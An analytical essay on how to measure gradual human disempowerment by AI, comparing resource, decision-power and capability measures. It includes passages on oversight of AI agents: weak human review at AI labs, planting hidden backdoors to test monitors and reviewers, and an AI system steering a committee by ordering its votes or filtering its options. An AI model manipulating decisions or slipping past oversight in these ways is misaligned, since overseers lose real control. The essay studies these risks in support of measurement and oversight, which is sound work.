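# Measuring human disempowerment by AI through lost capabilities rather than resources

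## What it means for people to lose power to AI, and what could be measured

Gradual disempowerment is a slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as artificial intelligence replaces human participation in them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) introduced the term to distinguish this possibility from the scenarios that AI safety researchers had mostly discussed, in which an AI system abruptly seizes control. The idea has since spread well beyond that field, and CBS News covered it in *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* (2026).

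A loss of power to AI would be hard to see because the usual signs of a society in trouble might be absent. People could remain numerous and prosperous, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, and could keep their formal authority, with parliaments still voting and managers still signing off on decisions, while their effective influence disappeared. Tracking the process therefore requires choosing what to measure, and possible measures can move in opposite directions. For example, a person's income may rise while she loses her say over decisions or the skill to do her own work. One possible measure comes from the capability approach, a framework in economics and philosophy for judging how people fare by what they are able to do and be.

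### Why institutions might stop serving people

Kulveit and colleagues begin by explaining why economies, governments and cultures serve people as well as they do. People control these systems explicitly when they vote and choose what to buy. They also have implicit control because the systems need them. A government funded by taxes on wages has a stake in a healthy and educated workforce, and it relies on officials, police and soldiers who can refuse to carry out its orders. Kulveit and colleagues think people underrate this implicit control because they have never lived without it.

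AI weakens institutions' need for people. Once machines do the work more cheaply or better, an institution can keep running without its people and has less reason to look after them. *Position*, the version of the paper published at the machine learning conference ICML, gives the example of a state that lives mainly on taxes from AI profits and so has little incentive to represent its citizens. People also lose explicit control, since consumers without wages have little to spend and a strike by replaceable workers doesn't stop the work. Where an institution already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those outcomes more effectively. Losses in one area then lead to losses in another. For example, companies that profit from replacing workers can use the money to shape regulation and public opinion, which brings them more profit. In the end state that Kulveit and colleagues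 describe, people can no longer command resources or influence outcomes, perhaps not even enough to sustain themselves, and cannot regain that ability.

In this argument, competition is enough to make people lose power, because decision-makers who keep people involved on principle lose ground to rivals who do not. The argument therefore doesn't require any AI system to have hostile aims, and if it is right, making each system do what its designers intend would not prevent the outcome.

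The strength of the argument depends on how much of people's influence today comes from being needed. Retired people do little paid work, yet they vote, own property and win elections for the parties they favour, which suggests that explicit control does not depend entirely on people's labour being needed. But retired people live in countries that still depend on younger people's labour, so we cannot infer from their case what would happen if nobody's labour were needed.

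About a year after the paper, one of its six authors, David Krueger, conceded in *Ten different ways of thinking about gradual disempowerment* that the concept had become jumbled together with the argument that it could happen and be catastrophic, both in public discussion and in his own mind. The two can be separated for measurement, because a researcher can track human influence without accepting the forecast that it will collapse. One of Krueger's ten readings is deskilling, in which people lose abilities such as critical thinking because they defer to AI so much. He says he does not see how this necessarily leads to total disempowerment. His doubt matters because individual skill is far easier to test in an experiment than a government's responsiveness, and a researcher could easily measure skill but present the results as findings about government responsiveness.

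### Metrics for the economy, culture and the state

Kulveit and colleagues propose separate indicators for the economy, culture and politics. For the economy, they start with the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers. They add the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, the amount of money AI systems spend without supervision, and how wealth is divided between AI-heavy industries and those that still rely on people. For culture, they suggest tracking how much of the most widely consumed content comes mainly from AI, how common and deep relationships between people and AI systems become, and changes in how culture is passed on. Their political indicators include the complexity of legislation (a rough sign of whether people can still understand it), the role of AI in courts, policymaking and security forces, and how much democratic procedures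 can change outcomes.

The measures added to the labour share matter because of what the authors call relative disempowerment, in which AI makes people richer in absolute terms while their influence over the economy falls. A chart of household income would show only improvement.

On the political side, *AI amplified democratic backsliding* shows how extensive such monitoring can be, combining 29 indicators specific to AI with 88 on the general health of democracy. It argues for watching small early signs because existing indices register threats only once they have materialised, and because a decline that AI contributes to may be harder to reverse than earlier ones.

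All these are lists of things to watch, and nobody has yet shown how to combine them into a single measure. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), which deals with the narrower field of military AI, still calls for exploratory research towards a formal framework that would clearly define gradual disempowerment. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* puts effective human agency on a scale from 0 to 1, but only as shorthand. To place a society on that scale, someone would have to judge which forms of influence matter and whose interests count, and a single number would not show how influence is spread among people.

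### From resources to capabilities

Development economists faced a similar difficulty long before AI, when they asked whether rising incomes meant better lives. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen set out the capability approach in a series of articles beginning in the 1970s, and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed it further. The terms below follow the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011).

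The standard illustration is a bicycle, a resource people want because it can take them places. How far it does so depends on what Sen calls conversion factors, which can be personal (whether the owner can ride), social (whether local custom allows women to cycle) or environmental (the state of the roads). Where these are favourable, the bicycle gives its owner a capability, the real opportunity to get about quickly. If she cycles to work, her mobility is also a functioning, something she actually does, but she has the capability even if she prefers to walk.

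Real opportunity is a stricter test than permission. A citizen may have the legal right to vote but lack the capability, because the polling station is 200 kilometres away and she has no transport. Her neighbour with a car has the capability but may stay at home out of indifference. Turnout figures count both of them as non-voters, with no record of the difference.

It also matters whether a person can take up several opportunities at once. A poor single parent might be able to hold a job with long hours or look after the children properly, but not both. Sen therefore considers a person's capability set, which is all the combinations of functionings the person could achieve.

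Sen developed this framework because he thought the two obvious measures of well-being, income and happiness, were inadequate. Income is inadequate because people differ in what they can do with the same amount. Someone who must spend much of her money on a wheelchair, for example, has less left for everything else than an able-bodied person with the same income. Happiness is inadequate because people in deprivation tend to cope by lowering their expectations, and then report being content with little. Philosophers call a desire that has adjusted to what is available an adaptive preference.

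In this scheme, an AI tool is a resource, and what it adds to a person's life depends on conversion factors, as with any other resource. Her skill at checking the tool's output is a personal factor. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a paper that applies Sen's ideas to testing AI systems, counts who holds power over a person as a social factor. On that view, the analysis should include the company that runs the tool as well as her employer. Unlike the bicycle, the tool may change the conversion factors as she uses it. For instance, she may get worse at checking its output because she seldom has to.

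Agency is the ability to set one's own goals and act on them. Sen distinguishes it from well-being, since a person may give up a promising career to fight for global justice, end up poorer and in danger, and still value having been free to do it. Control is having the say over a decision, which is different from getting the outcome one wants. A patient whose doctor picks the treatment she would have picked gets the outcome she wants without having had control. Alkire, who has written on how to measure agency, likewise lists control and effective power as separate terms. The distinction matters for AI because a system that chooses well on people's behalf could maintain or improve their outcomes while they lose control.

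### What adoption figures leave out

AI use is the easiest thing to count, such as how many people have an AI tool, how often they open it, and how much of their work they do with it. A short blog post, *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, objects that these figures do not separate empowering from disempowering use. If everyone used AI to write all their code, they would not necessarily have lost power in any important sense, and many people would see only a great deal of valuable help.

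The objection applies to several of the indicators that Kulveit and colleagues propose. If the fraction of corporate decisions made by AI doubles, managers may have handed over routine purchasing and kept control of strategy, or they may no longer understand what their firm is doing. The figure would be the same in both cases. Kulveit and colleagues recognise this gap and list distinguishing AI that augments people from AI that displaces their influence as an open research question.

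*CARE* (2026), a framework for judging AI tools in reproductive health, reaches the same conclusion using the capability approach. It judges tools by what they enable their users to do and be, and rejects usage statistics as a measure. An adoption figure shows that people have a resource, or at most that they use it, but not whether they can turn it into things they are able to do and be, which Sen calls conversion.

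To fill this gap, *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* suggests interviewing the people the numbers describe, or asking them directly whether they feel they have lost power. It also considers formal definitions of power from AI research, but warns that a person given a remote control for the universe gains little without knowing what the buttons do. Being able to predict the effects of one's actions may therefore matter as much as the range of effects one can cause. An artist who can realise a particular vision has a power that someone choosing among AI-generated pictures lacks. A reader's comment under the post makes a related point. A programming language for sound waves can produce any sound, yet a piano empowers most people more because its design suits human hands and ears, and this fit is an example of a conversion factor.

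The most practical suggestion is a test for rubber-stamping, where a person formally approves an AI system's decisions but no longer really examines them. An investigator slips in examples that the overseer should flag and counts how many get through. Another comment on the post notes that this test catches only the failures the investigator thought of and misses institutional reasons for inaction, such as fear of liability, which can keep an overseer quiet about a problem they have spotted.

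### One bookkeeper, several readings

In a hypothetical case, a bookkeeper adopts an AI tool that drafts the entries in her clients' accounts. She still approves every entry, but she now finishes twice as many accounts and earns 20% more. Someone then tests her in two ways, by planting ten errors among the drafts and by switching the tool off for a week.

| | Before the tool | With the tool | Tool switched off |
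|---|---|---|---|
| Income (before = 100) | 100 | 120 | not known |
| Accounts finished per week | 25 | 50 | 15 |
| Planted errors caught | not known | 3 of 10 | not known |

An adoption survey would record only that she is a full-time user. The rival positions on measuring disempowerment go beyond usage, and they lead to different conclusions about her.

On one view, people's power depends on their resources, such as income, wealth or the bargaining power of their labour. The bookkeeper's income has risen by 20%, so she has gained by that measure. Her bargaining power also depends on whether her clients will still need her next year, which can't be inferred from the rise.

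A second position is that power depends on who decides. Its supporters look for the decisive coalition, the group whose agreement is enough to settle a decision. She formally belongs to it, because no entry goes through without her approval. But she approved seven of the ten planted errors, so in practice the tool's draft settled those entries. This reading is limited because the table doesn't show how many errors she caught when checking a human colleague's work. If she caught only three in ten then too, she has lost no power to the tool.

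People who count capabilities ask what she is able to do and be, an approach the United Nations Human Development Index applies to whole countries. Her assisted ability, what she can do with the tool, has doubled from 25 accounts to 50, while her unaided ability has fallen from 25 to 15, a loss of 40%. The gap of 35 accounts measures her dependence, because she has that much of her ability only as long as the tool, or whoever runs it, continues to supply it. Supporters of this approach have to say which figure belongs in her capability set.

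One can also measure power by the goals a person can reach, whatever they are. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) builds a metric of human power on that idea. By this measure, the bookkeeper has gained power if she wants more money and a larger practice, but lost power if she wants to work without needing any software company's permission.

The last position defines disempowerment by distorted judgement rather than lost ability. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI assistants, defines situational disempowerment as holding false beliefs, making value judgements that are not one's own, or acting against one's values in a given situation. A bookkeeper who catches three of ten wrong entries and signs off the other seven believing they are right is disempowered to that extent, however much she earns. If she knows that her checks miss most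 errors and accepts the risk to handle the extra accounts, the same score is not evidence of distorted judgement.

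## The case for measuring resources

The bookkeeper's extra 20% is useful to her whatever she wants from life. She can save it in case her clients leave, hire a lawyer, give it to a political party or work fewer hours. Money, property and computing power serve almost any goal, so researchers can count them without first deciding which goals are worth having. Resources are also practical to count. Statistical offices already record income and output in the national accounts, so a researcher can compare 2026 with 1947. Nobody has a comparable record of how much say people had over decisions in 1947.

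People can also use resources to gain power over others. *Gradual Disempowerment Monthly Roundup* replaces an earlier typical example of economic power turning into political power, AI systems that lobby governments, with a more mundane one. It describes people with an economic interest in AI who are already using their economic power to gain political influence.

### The strategy-stealing assumption

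*The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) makes the most ambitious argument for counting resources. Its name comes from game theory. In noughts and crosses, the second player cannot have a winning strategy, because the first player could make any opening move and then follow that strategy herself, and an extra mark never hurts. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, applies the idea to competition between people and unaligned AI systems, whose aims differ from people's. He assumes that whatever such a system does to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of people of similar size can do something analogous and gain about as much flexible influence, which they can decide later how to use.

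Suppose people hold 99% of the world's resources and unaligned AI systems hold 1%. People could then be divided into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI systems. If every group can copy whatever the AI systems do, each group should end up with as much influence as the AI systems, and people together should keep about 99% of the influence. On this reasoning, which Christiano takes from the researcher Jessica Taylor, a group's share of resources today roughly determines its share of influence in the long run. A fall in people's share of resources from 99% to 60% would then be a direct forecast of how much influence they will lose.

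Christiano offers this as an assumption to use in arguments, and he discusses many ways it can fail. For it to hold, people need AI systems that serve their goals as competently as other systems serve simpler ones, which is difficult when a goal is hard to check. An owner can easily see whether an AI system raised a company's profits, but not whether it made the customers' lives better. Institutions that pursue easily checked goals are also easier to build, and groups coordinate more easily around simple goals. People also have to stay alive and work out what they want, without AI systems persuading them to want something else. Taylor's argument treats influence as a fixed total to divide, but a party willing to destroy things can use threats to extract more than its share. Finally, people who care less than others about the distant future will have less influence over it.

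In the comments on the post, the researcher Wei Dai objected that people make mistakes about their own interests, that an AI system that respects those mistakes will lose ground to one that doesn't, and that people may not understand a subtle strategy well enough to copy it. Christiano replied that he had in mind broad instructions, such as making money for someone while keeping her in control of the company and its profits, rather than narrow ones, such as starting a car company. But he shared part of the worry, and was particularly concerned that people might hand their resources to an unaligned AI system because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

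Most of these conditions concern people's judgement and their control over their own AI systems, which measures of income and wealth don't cover. If the conditions are not met, people could hold 99% of the resources on paper and still steadily lose influence.

### How the labour share works

To calculate the labour share, statisticians divide workers' pay, including benefits and the payroll taxes that employers pay, by the value of output. Suppose a firm's output, after it has paid its suppliers, is worth $1 million a year. If its workers receive $600,000 and its owners keep $400,000, the labour share is 60%. The firm then adopts AI, its output rises to $1.5 million, and the same workers' total pay rises to $750,000. The workers are 25% better off, but the labour share has fallen to 50%.

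The fall in the workers' share matters because some things are in fixed supply, such as land near a city centre or a minister's time. Before the change, the owners had two dollars to bid for these things for every three the workers had. Now the two groups have equal amounts, so the workers are more easily outbid for the land, even though they can afford more groceries.

The latest American figures show the same pattern. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) puts the labour share at 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. After inflation, hourly pay rose 1.0% over the year, while output per hour rose 2.1%. The figures are preliminary and cover businesses outside farming, which produce about three quarters of GDP. Earlier releases also reported record lows of 53.8% for the last quarter of 2025 and 53.7% for the first quarter of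 2026. The bureau has since revised its data back to 2021, so the size of the recent drop is less certain than its direction.

AI cannot explain most of the decline in the American labour share, which began long before chatbots. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, cite official data showing a fall from 67.8% in 1987 to 58.4% in 2019. Official series differ in coverage, so these figures are not directly comparable with the 53.0%. Economists have blamed technology, globalisation, weaker unions, changes in market structure and demographic change. Another record low in 2027 would not by itself show that AI caused it.

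A falling labour share need not make workers poorer, either. Autor and Kausik start from a simple identity:

hourly wage = labour share × output per hour

Automation lowers the first term but may raise the second by more, as in the firm above. Using American data from 1954 to 2019, they estimate that a 1% fall in the labour share, such as from 60% to 59.4%, raised the average wage by about 2.4%. They attribute about 16% of real wage growth over the period to the declining share. They also estimate that a further fall would raise average wages in all twelve industrialised countries they studied.

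Their result assumes competitive markets. They expect wages to fall too if the labour share falls because dominant firms use their market power. Workers can therefore become richer or poorer as the labour share falls, so an analyst also has to look at real pay.

### Wealth, computing power and taxes

If AI did all the work, labour's share of income would fall to zero and the owners of capital would receive all of it. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the original argument, points out that those owners would be people. Even if AI systems earned wages, competition might push their pay down to subsistence level, because computing power can be expanded quickly, and governments could tax whatever was left at more than 50%. People would still have most of the money, and as consumers they would still shape what the economy and culture produced. But only a small fraction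 of people own much capital, so according to the notes, economic power would become concentrated among them rather than pass to machines.

If that is right, the distribution of wealth becomes more informative than the labour share as wages shrink. A fall in the share of wealth held by the poorer 90% of households would show most people losing power to a few. A loss of power to AI systems would be harder to see, because they do not legally own property and people's share of wealth would therefore stay at 100%. Detecting it would require counting the assets that AI systems manage without supervision.

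Computing power should be measured separately because AI turns it into work. Whoever owns enough of it can replace employees, and everyone else has to rent it. If people were losing power in this way, a growing share of AI chips would belong to a few companies or governments. Judging by investment, which is an indirect guide to who owns the chips, use of AI has spread much further than ownership. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that AI investment is heavily concentrated in a small number of countries, companies and deals, although generative AI reached about 53% of the population within three years.

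The share of a government's revenue that comes from taxing labour indicates whether it still needs its citizens to work. If wage and payroll taxes fell from half of its revenue to a tenth, most of its citizens could lose their jobs without greatly reducing its income. The nearest precedent is economies rich in oil and minerals, which Autor and Kausik note typically have low labour shares, wide disparities in wealth and poor records of democratic freedom. Their counterexample is Norway, a democracy that puts its oil profits into a public fund that plausibly benefits most of its citizens.

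Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, so its experience suggests that established institutions can keep sharing oil revenue. It is weaker evidence about advanced AI, because the Norwegian state still needs Norwegians as workers, officials and soldiers. The tax measure can also mislead, since a government that replaces payroll taxes with a sales tax still depends on its workers.

### A public dashboard

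Some of these figures are already on public display. *Tracking AI Influence*, a website built around gradual disempowerment, gathers metrics on AI's influence over economic, cultural and social systems, along with related news. A more narrowly economic dashboard, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026), follows 12 American indicators for signs that AI is causing explosive growth. They cover:

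- growth in output and productivity
- interest rates
- capital's share of income, both overall and along supply chains
- the weight of computing equipment, software and research in the capital stock
- energy use and electricity generation

Capital's share is the counterpart of the labour share, and it would head towards 100% if machines replaced workers.

To grade an indicator, the lab fits a trend to its data, typically from 1997 to 2019. It then simulates the range of values expected after 2019 if the indicator had stayed around its 2010 level. A recent value at or above the 95th percentile of that range counts as strong evidence of transformation, and one between the 80th and 95th counts as mild evidence. In July 2026 the lab graded two indicators as strong, four as mild and six as neutral, and saw no decisive evidence overall.

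The capital share was one of the two indicators graded strong. But because the benchmark stays flat after 2010, any indicator that keeps climbing as it did before will eventually earn a strong grade. The lab does this deliberately and counts a trend that continues as evidence. Its note on the capital share describes a continuing historical rise, so the grade does not show that AI has changed the trend.

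National totals can also hide losses within a group. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) uses payroll records from 25,000 firms to compare occupations by their exposure to AI. Since late 2022, employment in the most exposed occupations has grown by 1.1% a year overall but shrunk by 3.8% a year among workers aged 22 to 25. Young workers make up only 7.4% of employment in the sample, so they could lose much of their bargaining power before total employment changed noticeably. Researchers disagree about how much of the decline in young workers' employment AI has caused.

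The dashboard's indicators measure economic transformation, and they are not enough on their own to measure human power. All 12 could reach the strongest grade even in a country where every citizen owned an equal share of the machines.

### Sri Lanka, Brazil and Mexico

Sen's objection to measuring income, that conversion factors vary, applies to countries as well as individuals. *External Capabilities* (Foster and Handy, 2008) summarises his comparison of several countries using data from 1980 to 1982. Sri Lanka had a much lower income per person than Brazil or Mexico, so an income ranking would have put it last of the three, but its people lived longest and its infant mortality was lowest.

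Foster and Handy cite a study which found that economic growth raised life expectancy in poor countries entirely by reducing poverty and increasing public spending on health. Income therefore helped people survive only when it reached the poor or paid for health care. Another study they cite found that income in Chile was a poor guide to who lacked education, health or adequate nutrition for their children.

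A defender of resource measures can answer that clinics are resources too, so the comparison shows only that private income is too narrow a measure. The comparison is also about survival, while the strategy-stealing assumption is about influence, and Sri Lankans could live longer than Brazilians without having more say over their government. But the objection applies to influence too, because people differ in how well they can turn money into it. For example, a citizen who cannot read a planning notice gains little from being able to afford a lawyer to contest it.

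Equal access to an AI model can produce unequal ability in the same way. Suppose a second bookkeeper earns the same income and pays for the same tool, but catches nine of the ten planted errors where the first caught three. Only the second can give her clients accounts they have good reason to trust. In an older example from Foster and Handy, a family with access to a local internet kiosk still needs someone who can read English if much of the information is in English. AI translation now removes much of that barrier, so AI can narrow differences in conversion as well as create them.

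### When the labour share falls and people gain

Resource figures can also suggest a loss where people have gained. For example, the residents of a town might jointly own the machines that do most of its work. If they cut their working week from 40 hours to 20, and their dividends more than replaced the lost wages, the town's labour share could drop from 60% to 30%. Judged by that figure alone, the residents would have lost power. But they would be able to do and be more than before, because they would have more time to raise children, make music or sit on the council.

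Counting wealth would correct this mistake, because the residents own the machines. But it would miss what people gain from using AI that costs them little or nothing, since that gain doesn't appear in anyone's income or wealth. Stanford HAI estimates that the consumer surplus from generative AI in the United States, the value users get beyond what they pay, reached $172 billion a year by early 2026.

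The best argument for measuring resources is that people can easily lose abilities that don't rest on resources of their own. Suppose the residents of a town can work a shorter week because they own the machines there. If an outside company owned the machines and gave the residents the same income as a gift, they could do all the same things, but only until the company stopped paying. The capability approach can accommodate this concern, and the Human Development Index includes income alongside health and education. Resources are therefore worth measuring, though the index's other components reflect that income alone is not enough.

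## The case for measuring who decides

A town that lives on an outside company's gifts has no say in the decision its income depends on. People who argue for measuring decision-making power think this is the real loss. Whoever makes the decisions can tax wealth, change the rules on who may own it or switch a machine off, so people who keep that power can repair most other losses. Benjamin Boudreaux, a policy researcher at the American research organisation RAND, similarly describes agency in RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026) as the capacity that lets people pursue everything else they care about.

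Measuring who decides also suits disempowerment that happens slowly. Boudreaux argues that each decision to delegate something to AI may make perfect sense, yet millions of them can add up to no human really deciding anything. People might welcome each of these steps as a convenience.

### The RAND model

Boudreaux and the mathematician Alvin Moon formalize this idea in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (2026). Their model starts from social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn their members' preferences into joint decisions. It describes decision-making in terms of decisive coalitions, which are groups that can settle a matter. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would make it no longer decisive. In a committee of five that decides by majority, four members who agree form a decisive coalition but not a minimal one, because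 three would be enough.

Moon and Boudreaux propose three metrics:

- the distribution of decisive coalitions, or how the power to settle decisions is spread
- the size of the minimal coalitions
- the composition of the minimal coalitions, including how many of their members are human

They also identify three ways AI can reduce human agency. Fewer people may take part in decisions, AI systems may join the groups that decide, or AI systems may shape which options reach the people deciding.

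An invented example, not taken from Moon and Boudreaux, can illustrate the metrics. A five-member committee decides by majority. There are ten ways to choose three members out of five, so the committee has ten minimal coalitions. AI systems then take over the seats one at a time.

| AI seats | All-human coalitions | Mixed coalitions | All-AI coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
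| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |

There are always ten minimal coalitions, each with three members, so only their composition changes. Handing over the first seat causes the largest drop, removing six of the ten all-human coalitions although people still hold 80% of the seats. With two AI seats, people can settle a matter without AI support only if all three of them agree, and with three AI seats they cannot do so at all.

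Coalition size matters when people leave and nobody replaces them. If two of the five members retire because AI now does most of the committee's preparatory work, two of the remaining three can decide any matter. Every coalition is still human, but power is concentrated among fewer people.

The table treats the members as independent, but copies of the same AI model may not be. If two AI members always vote together, they lose only when all three people oppose them. The table's row for two AI seats would be the same whether they voted together or independently.

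In the model's formal end state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices, and people outside it can no longer affect any decision. If the coalition has only one member, this is a dictatorship. Under Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, the best-known result of social choice theory, any rule for combining rankings of three or more options must be a dictatorship if it meets a few conditions that look reasonable. But a single minimal coalition is not always a bad sign, since a jury that must be unanimous also has only one, made up of all its jurors. Whether the end state is a loss of human power therefore depends on who is in the coalition.

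### Steering a committee without a vote

Boudreaux considers control of the agenda the subtlest of the three mechanisms, because people never learn about the options an AI system leaves out. Suppose the committee again consists of five people, and they ask an AI system to cut 40 bids for a contract down to three. All ten minimal coalitions consist only of people, so a count of votes would show people in full control. But the AI system has already rejected 37 bids that the committee might have preferred.

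An analyst could correct the count by treating the AI system as a member with a veto. A bid would then need the system's approval and three votes, so each minimal coalition would have four members, including the system. But this correction is right only if the committee never looks at bids the system rejects. The analyst has to watch the committee at work to find out, because the voting rules don't show whether it does.

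An AI system could also steer the committee without hiding anything. Suppose there are only three bids, and the members rank them as follows.

| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 1 | C | A | B |

A majority of the committee prefers bid A to B, a majority prefers B to C, and a majority prefers C to A. If the committee votes on two bids and then compares the winner with the third, the order determines the result. Starting with B against C gives the contract to A, starting with A against C gives it to B, and starting with A against B gives it to C. An AI system that schedules the votes can therefore choose the winner, as long as members vote for the bid they prefer in each vote. This works only when majority preferences form a cycle, because a bid that would beat each of the others wins in any order.

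### Formal and real control

A person has formal control over a decision if it needs her approval, and real control if her judgement affects the outcome. The gap between them is already wide at the companies that build AI. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026), a report from the safety lab Apollo Research, describes how these companies are delegating their own research and development to AI agents. People still make the most consequential decisions, such as whether to deploy a model. But AI agents now lead 26% of research and development at Anthropic, up from less than 1% in February 2026. The report estimates that people review less than 0.01% of agent activity at these companies. At Anthropic, AI monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, and staff review about 50 of them after automated filtering and summarising.

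The staff who review those 50 transcripts may examine them carefully, but AI systems have largely determined which transcripts the staff see. Agenda control can therefore weaken oversight even when nobody is rubber-stamping.

Pistillo and colleagues propose planting errors to find out how much human control is real, as *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* also suggested. One test is to plant flaws in the agents' work, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, and count how many get past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers. Another is to give managers flawed proposals for decisions that the company reserves for people, and count how many they override.

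Regulators in the United States already require similar tests in other fields. The Transportation Security Administration projects images of fictitious weapons onto airport screeners' X-ray feeds, and clinical laboratories must analyze samples without being told the correct results. AI companies have let outsiders run tests like these on their automated monitors, but according to Pistillo and colleagues, nobody has run or published a comparable test of the human reviewers. Such tests probably overstate how much reviewers catch in ordinary work, because people behave differently when they suspect a test.

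Override rates are easier to collect, and Boudreaux lists them among the trends to watch. But a falling rate may mean that people have stopped checking or that the AI system is making fewer mistakes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on using AI to build and test software, therefore recommends comparing the override rate with the system's measured error rate. An operator who never overrides a system known to make mistakes is not really reviewing its work.

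An operator whose override rate matches the system's error rate may still be reviewing badly. If the system gets 20 of 500 decisions wrong and she overrides 20, her override rate matches its 4% error rate, but she may have overridden 20 correct decisions and approved all the wrong ones. Planted errors can reveal this because the investigator knows the right answers. The paper also recommends that operators record their own judgement before they see the machine's, so that an investigator can tell how often they really disagree with it.

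### How well people catch a machine's mistakes

A recent experiment with face recognition shows why a low catch rate can be hard to interpret. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) tested how well 801 untrained volunteers could catch the mistakes of four commercial algorithms. These algorithms score how similar two faces are and report a match if the score passes a threshold, which the operator can raise for greater security.

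Each volunteer judged 12 pairs of photographs chosen for one algorithm, on a seven-point scale from certainty that the people were different to certainty that they were the same. Three pairs did show the same person. The other nine showed different people whom the algorithm would have wrongly matched:

- three at a setting that wrongly matches 1 in 1,000 pairs of different people
- three even at a setting that wrongly matches 1 in 10,000
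- three even at a setting that wrongly matches 1 in 100,000

The volunteers caught some of the false matches, and their performance varied with the algorithm. Stricter settings produce fewer false matches, but the volunteers were less likely to catch the ones that remained. Human review may therefore catch the smallest share of errors where security matters most.

The volunteers did not see the algorithms' verdicts, so deference to a machine cannot explain what they missed. An overseer can think for herself and still have little real control if she cannot see the machine's errors. The researchers chose the most similar faces in each range, so people would probably be better at spotting a typical mistake.

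People do defer to AI in other settings. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants checked labels suggested by AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, or when they viewed AI more favourably. A better interface may not solve the problem. In user studies for *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new interface helped people find an AI agent's errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy.

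People also reject good advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), a sample from the US Military Academy at West Point followed incorrect AI advice at a rate of only 9.0%, and a sample from the general public at a rate of only 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice. Judges also often depart from algorithmic recommendations. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, reports a trial in which judges followed a risk-assessment tool 70% of the time, and several other studies found that people frequently overrode such tools.

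These results are evidence that some human approvals are more than a formality. But an override shows only that someone has real control, and she may use it badly. In a sentencing study cited in the review, judges' departures from algorithmic advice were associated with longer sentences for black convicts, which may reflect bias.

### Getting what one wants without control

The main objection to measuring who decides is that control is only one part of agency. In *Concepts and Measures of Agency*, Alkire (2008) describes Sen's distinction between control and effective power. A person can have control without achieving her goal. She has effective power if the result is what she would have chosen and happens because she would have chosen it, whoever carries it out.

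In *Capability and Freedom*, Pettit (2001) discusses Sen's example of an unconscious patient. Her doctors withhold a treatment because they know she would refuse it, although they think it would make her more likely to recover. She cannot control anything, but Sen thinks the doctors have respected her liberty.

An AI system could serve the committee in the same way. Suppose it awards every contract as the members would have done, and changes its choices when their priorities change. No human coalition decides anything any more, but the members keep their effective power. Conversely, a committee of five may have complete control over a decision and vote unanimously for a new bus route, but not get it because no company is willing to run it. A count of deciders would rank the second committee above the first, although only the first gets what it wants.

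Boudreaux says that in many ways his own agency has grown with AI, because he can now build apps and simulations he never thought he could make. This is consistent with his model, which concerns collective agency. A person may become able to do more on her own while people together have less say.

Poverty researchers have faced a similar problem with surveys. Alkire observes that most measures of agency capture control. A standard question in the Demographic and Health Surveys, for example, asks who usually decides on major household purchases. A woman who answers that her husband does may have no say, or she may be glad to leave the decision to him. Alsop and Heinsohn, whom Alkire cites, recommend also asking whether she could make the decision if she wished. An auditor could put the same question to a manager who has delegated purchasing to an AI system.

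Effective power still requires more than a good outcome. If the AI system favours the bids the committee likes, but would choose the same ones whatever the members wanted, the members have only been lucky. A researcher could test this by changing the members' instructions and checking whether the system's choices change too.

Supporters of measuring control can reply that whoever grants an outcome can also take it back. The patient's wishes count only as long as her doctors respect them, and the committee is in a similar position if it cannot overrule or replace its AI system. Pettit, who otherwise defends Sen, argues that freedom must not depend on other people's favour. Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might be unable to recover control in the end state of Moon and Boudreaux's model. The AI systems would have to agree to give it back, people might no longer have the skills to use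 it, and removing AI from so many institutions would be costly and complex.

This reply is strong where people cannot reverse a delegation, but not every delegation is a loss. A committee gives up little by letting an AI system award this month's contracts if it could take the work back next month. Its right to dismiss the system is worth much less if none of its members can still judge a bid. A count of who decides today therefore needs to be read alongside evidence on whether people could decide again. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making.

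## The case for measuring what people can do and be

A committee's ability to take a decision back from an AI system depends partly on what its members can still do. Supporters of the capability approach would measure these abilities and opportunities directly, because they think money and votes matter mainly for what people can do with them.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a village where food is plentiful but a villager may still be undernourished because she has nothing to exchange for food, has no legal claim to any, or has intestinal parasites. Checking whether people are well nourished would detect all of these problems, which measuring the food supply would miss. Starting from ends such as nourishment also lets an analyst avoid assuming in advance which means matter most. This is useful for studying AI's effects, because nobody yet knows whether people will lose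 more through their wages, their institutions or their skills.

The approach also allows for differences between people, such as those between the two bookkeepers who pay for the same tool but are not equally good at checking its work. Capability theorists have long argued that measuring resources is biased against disabled people. Lundgard (2020) argues in *Measuring Justice in Machine Learning* that AI systems have the same bias when their designers define fairness as the right division of resources.

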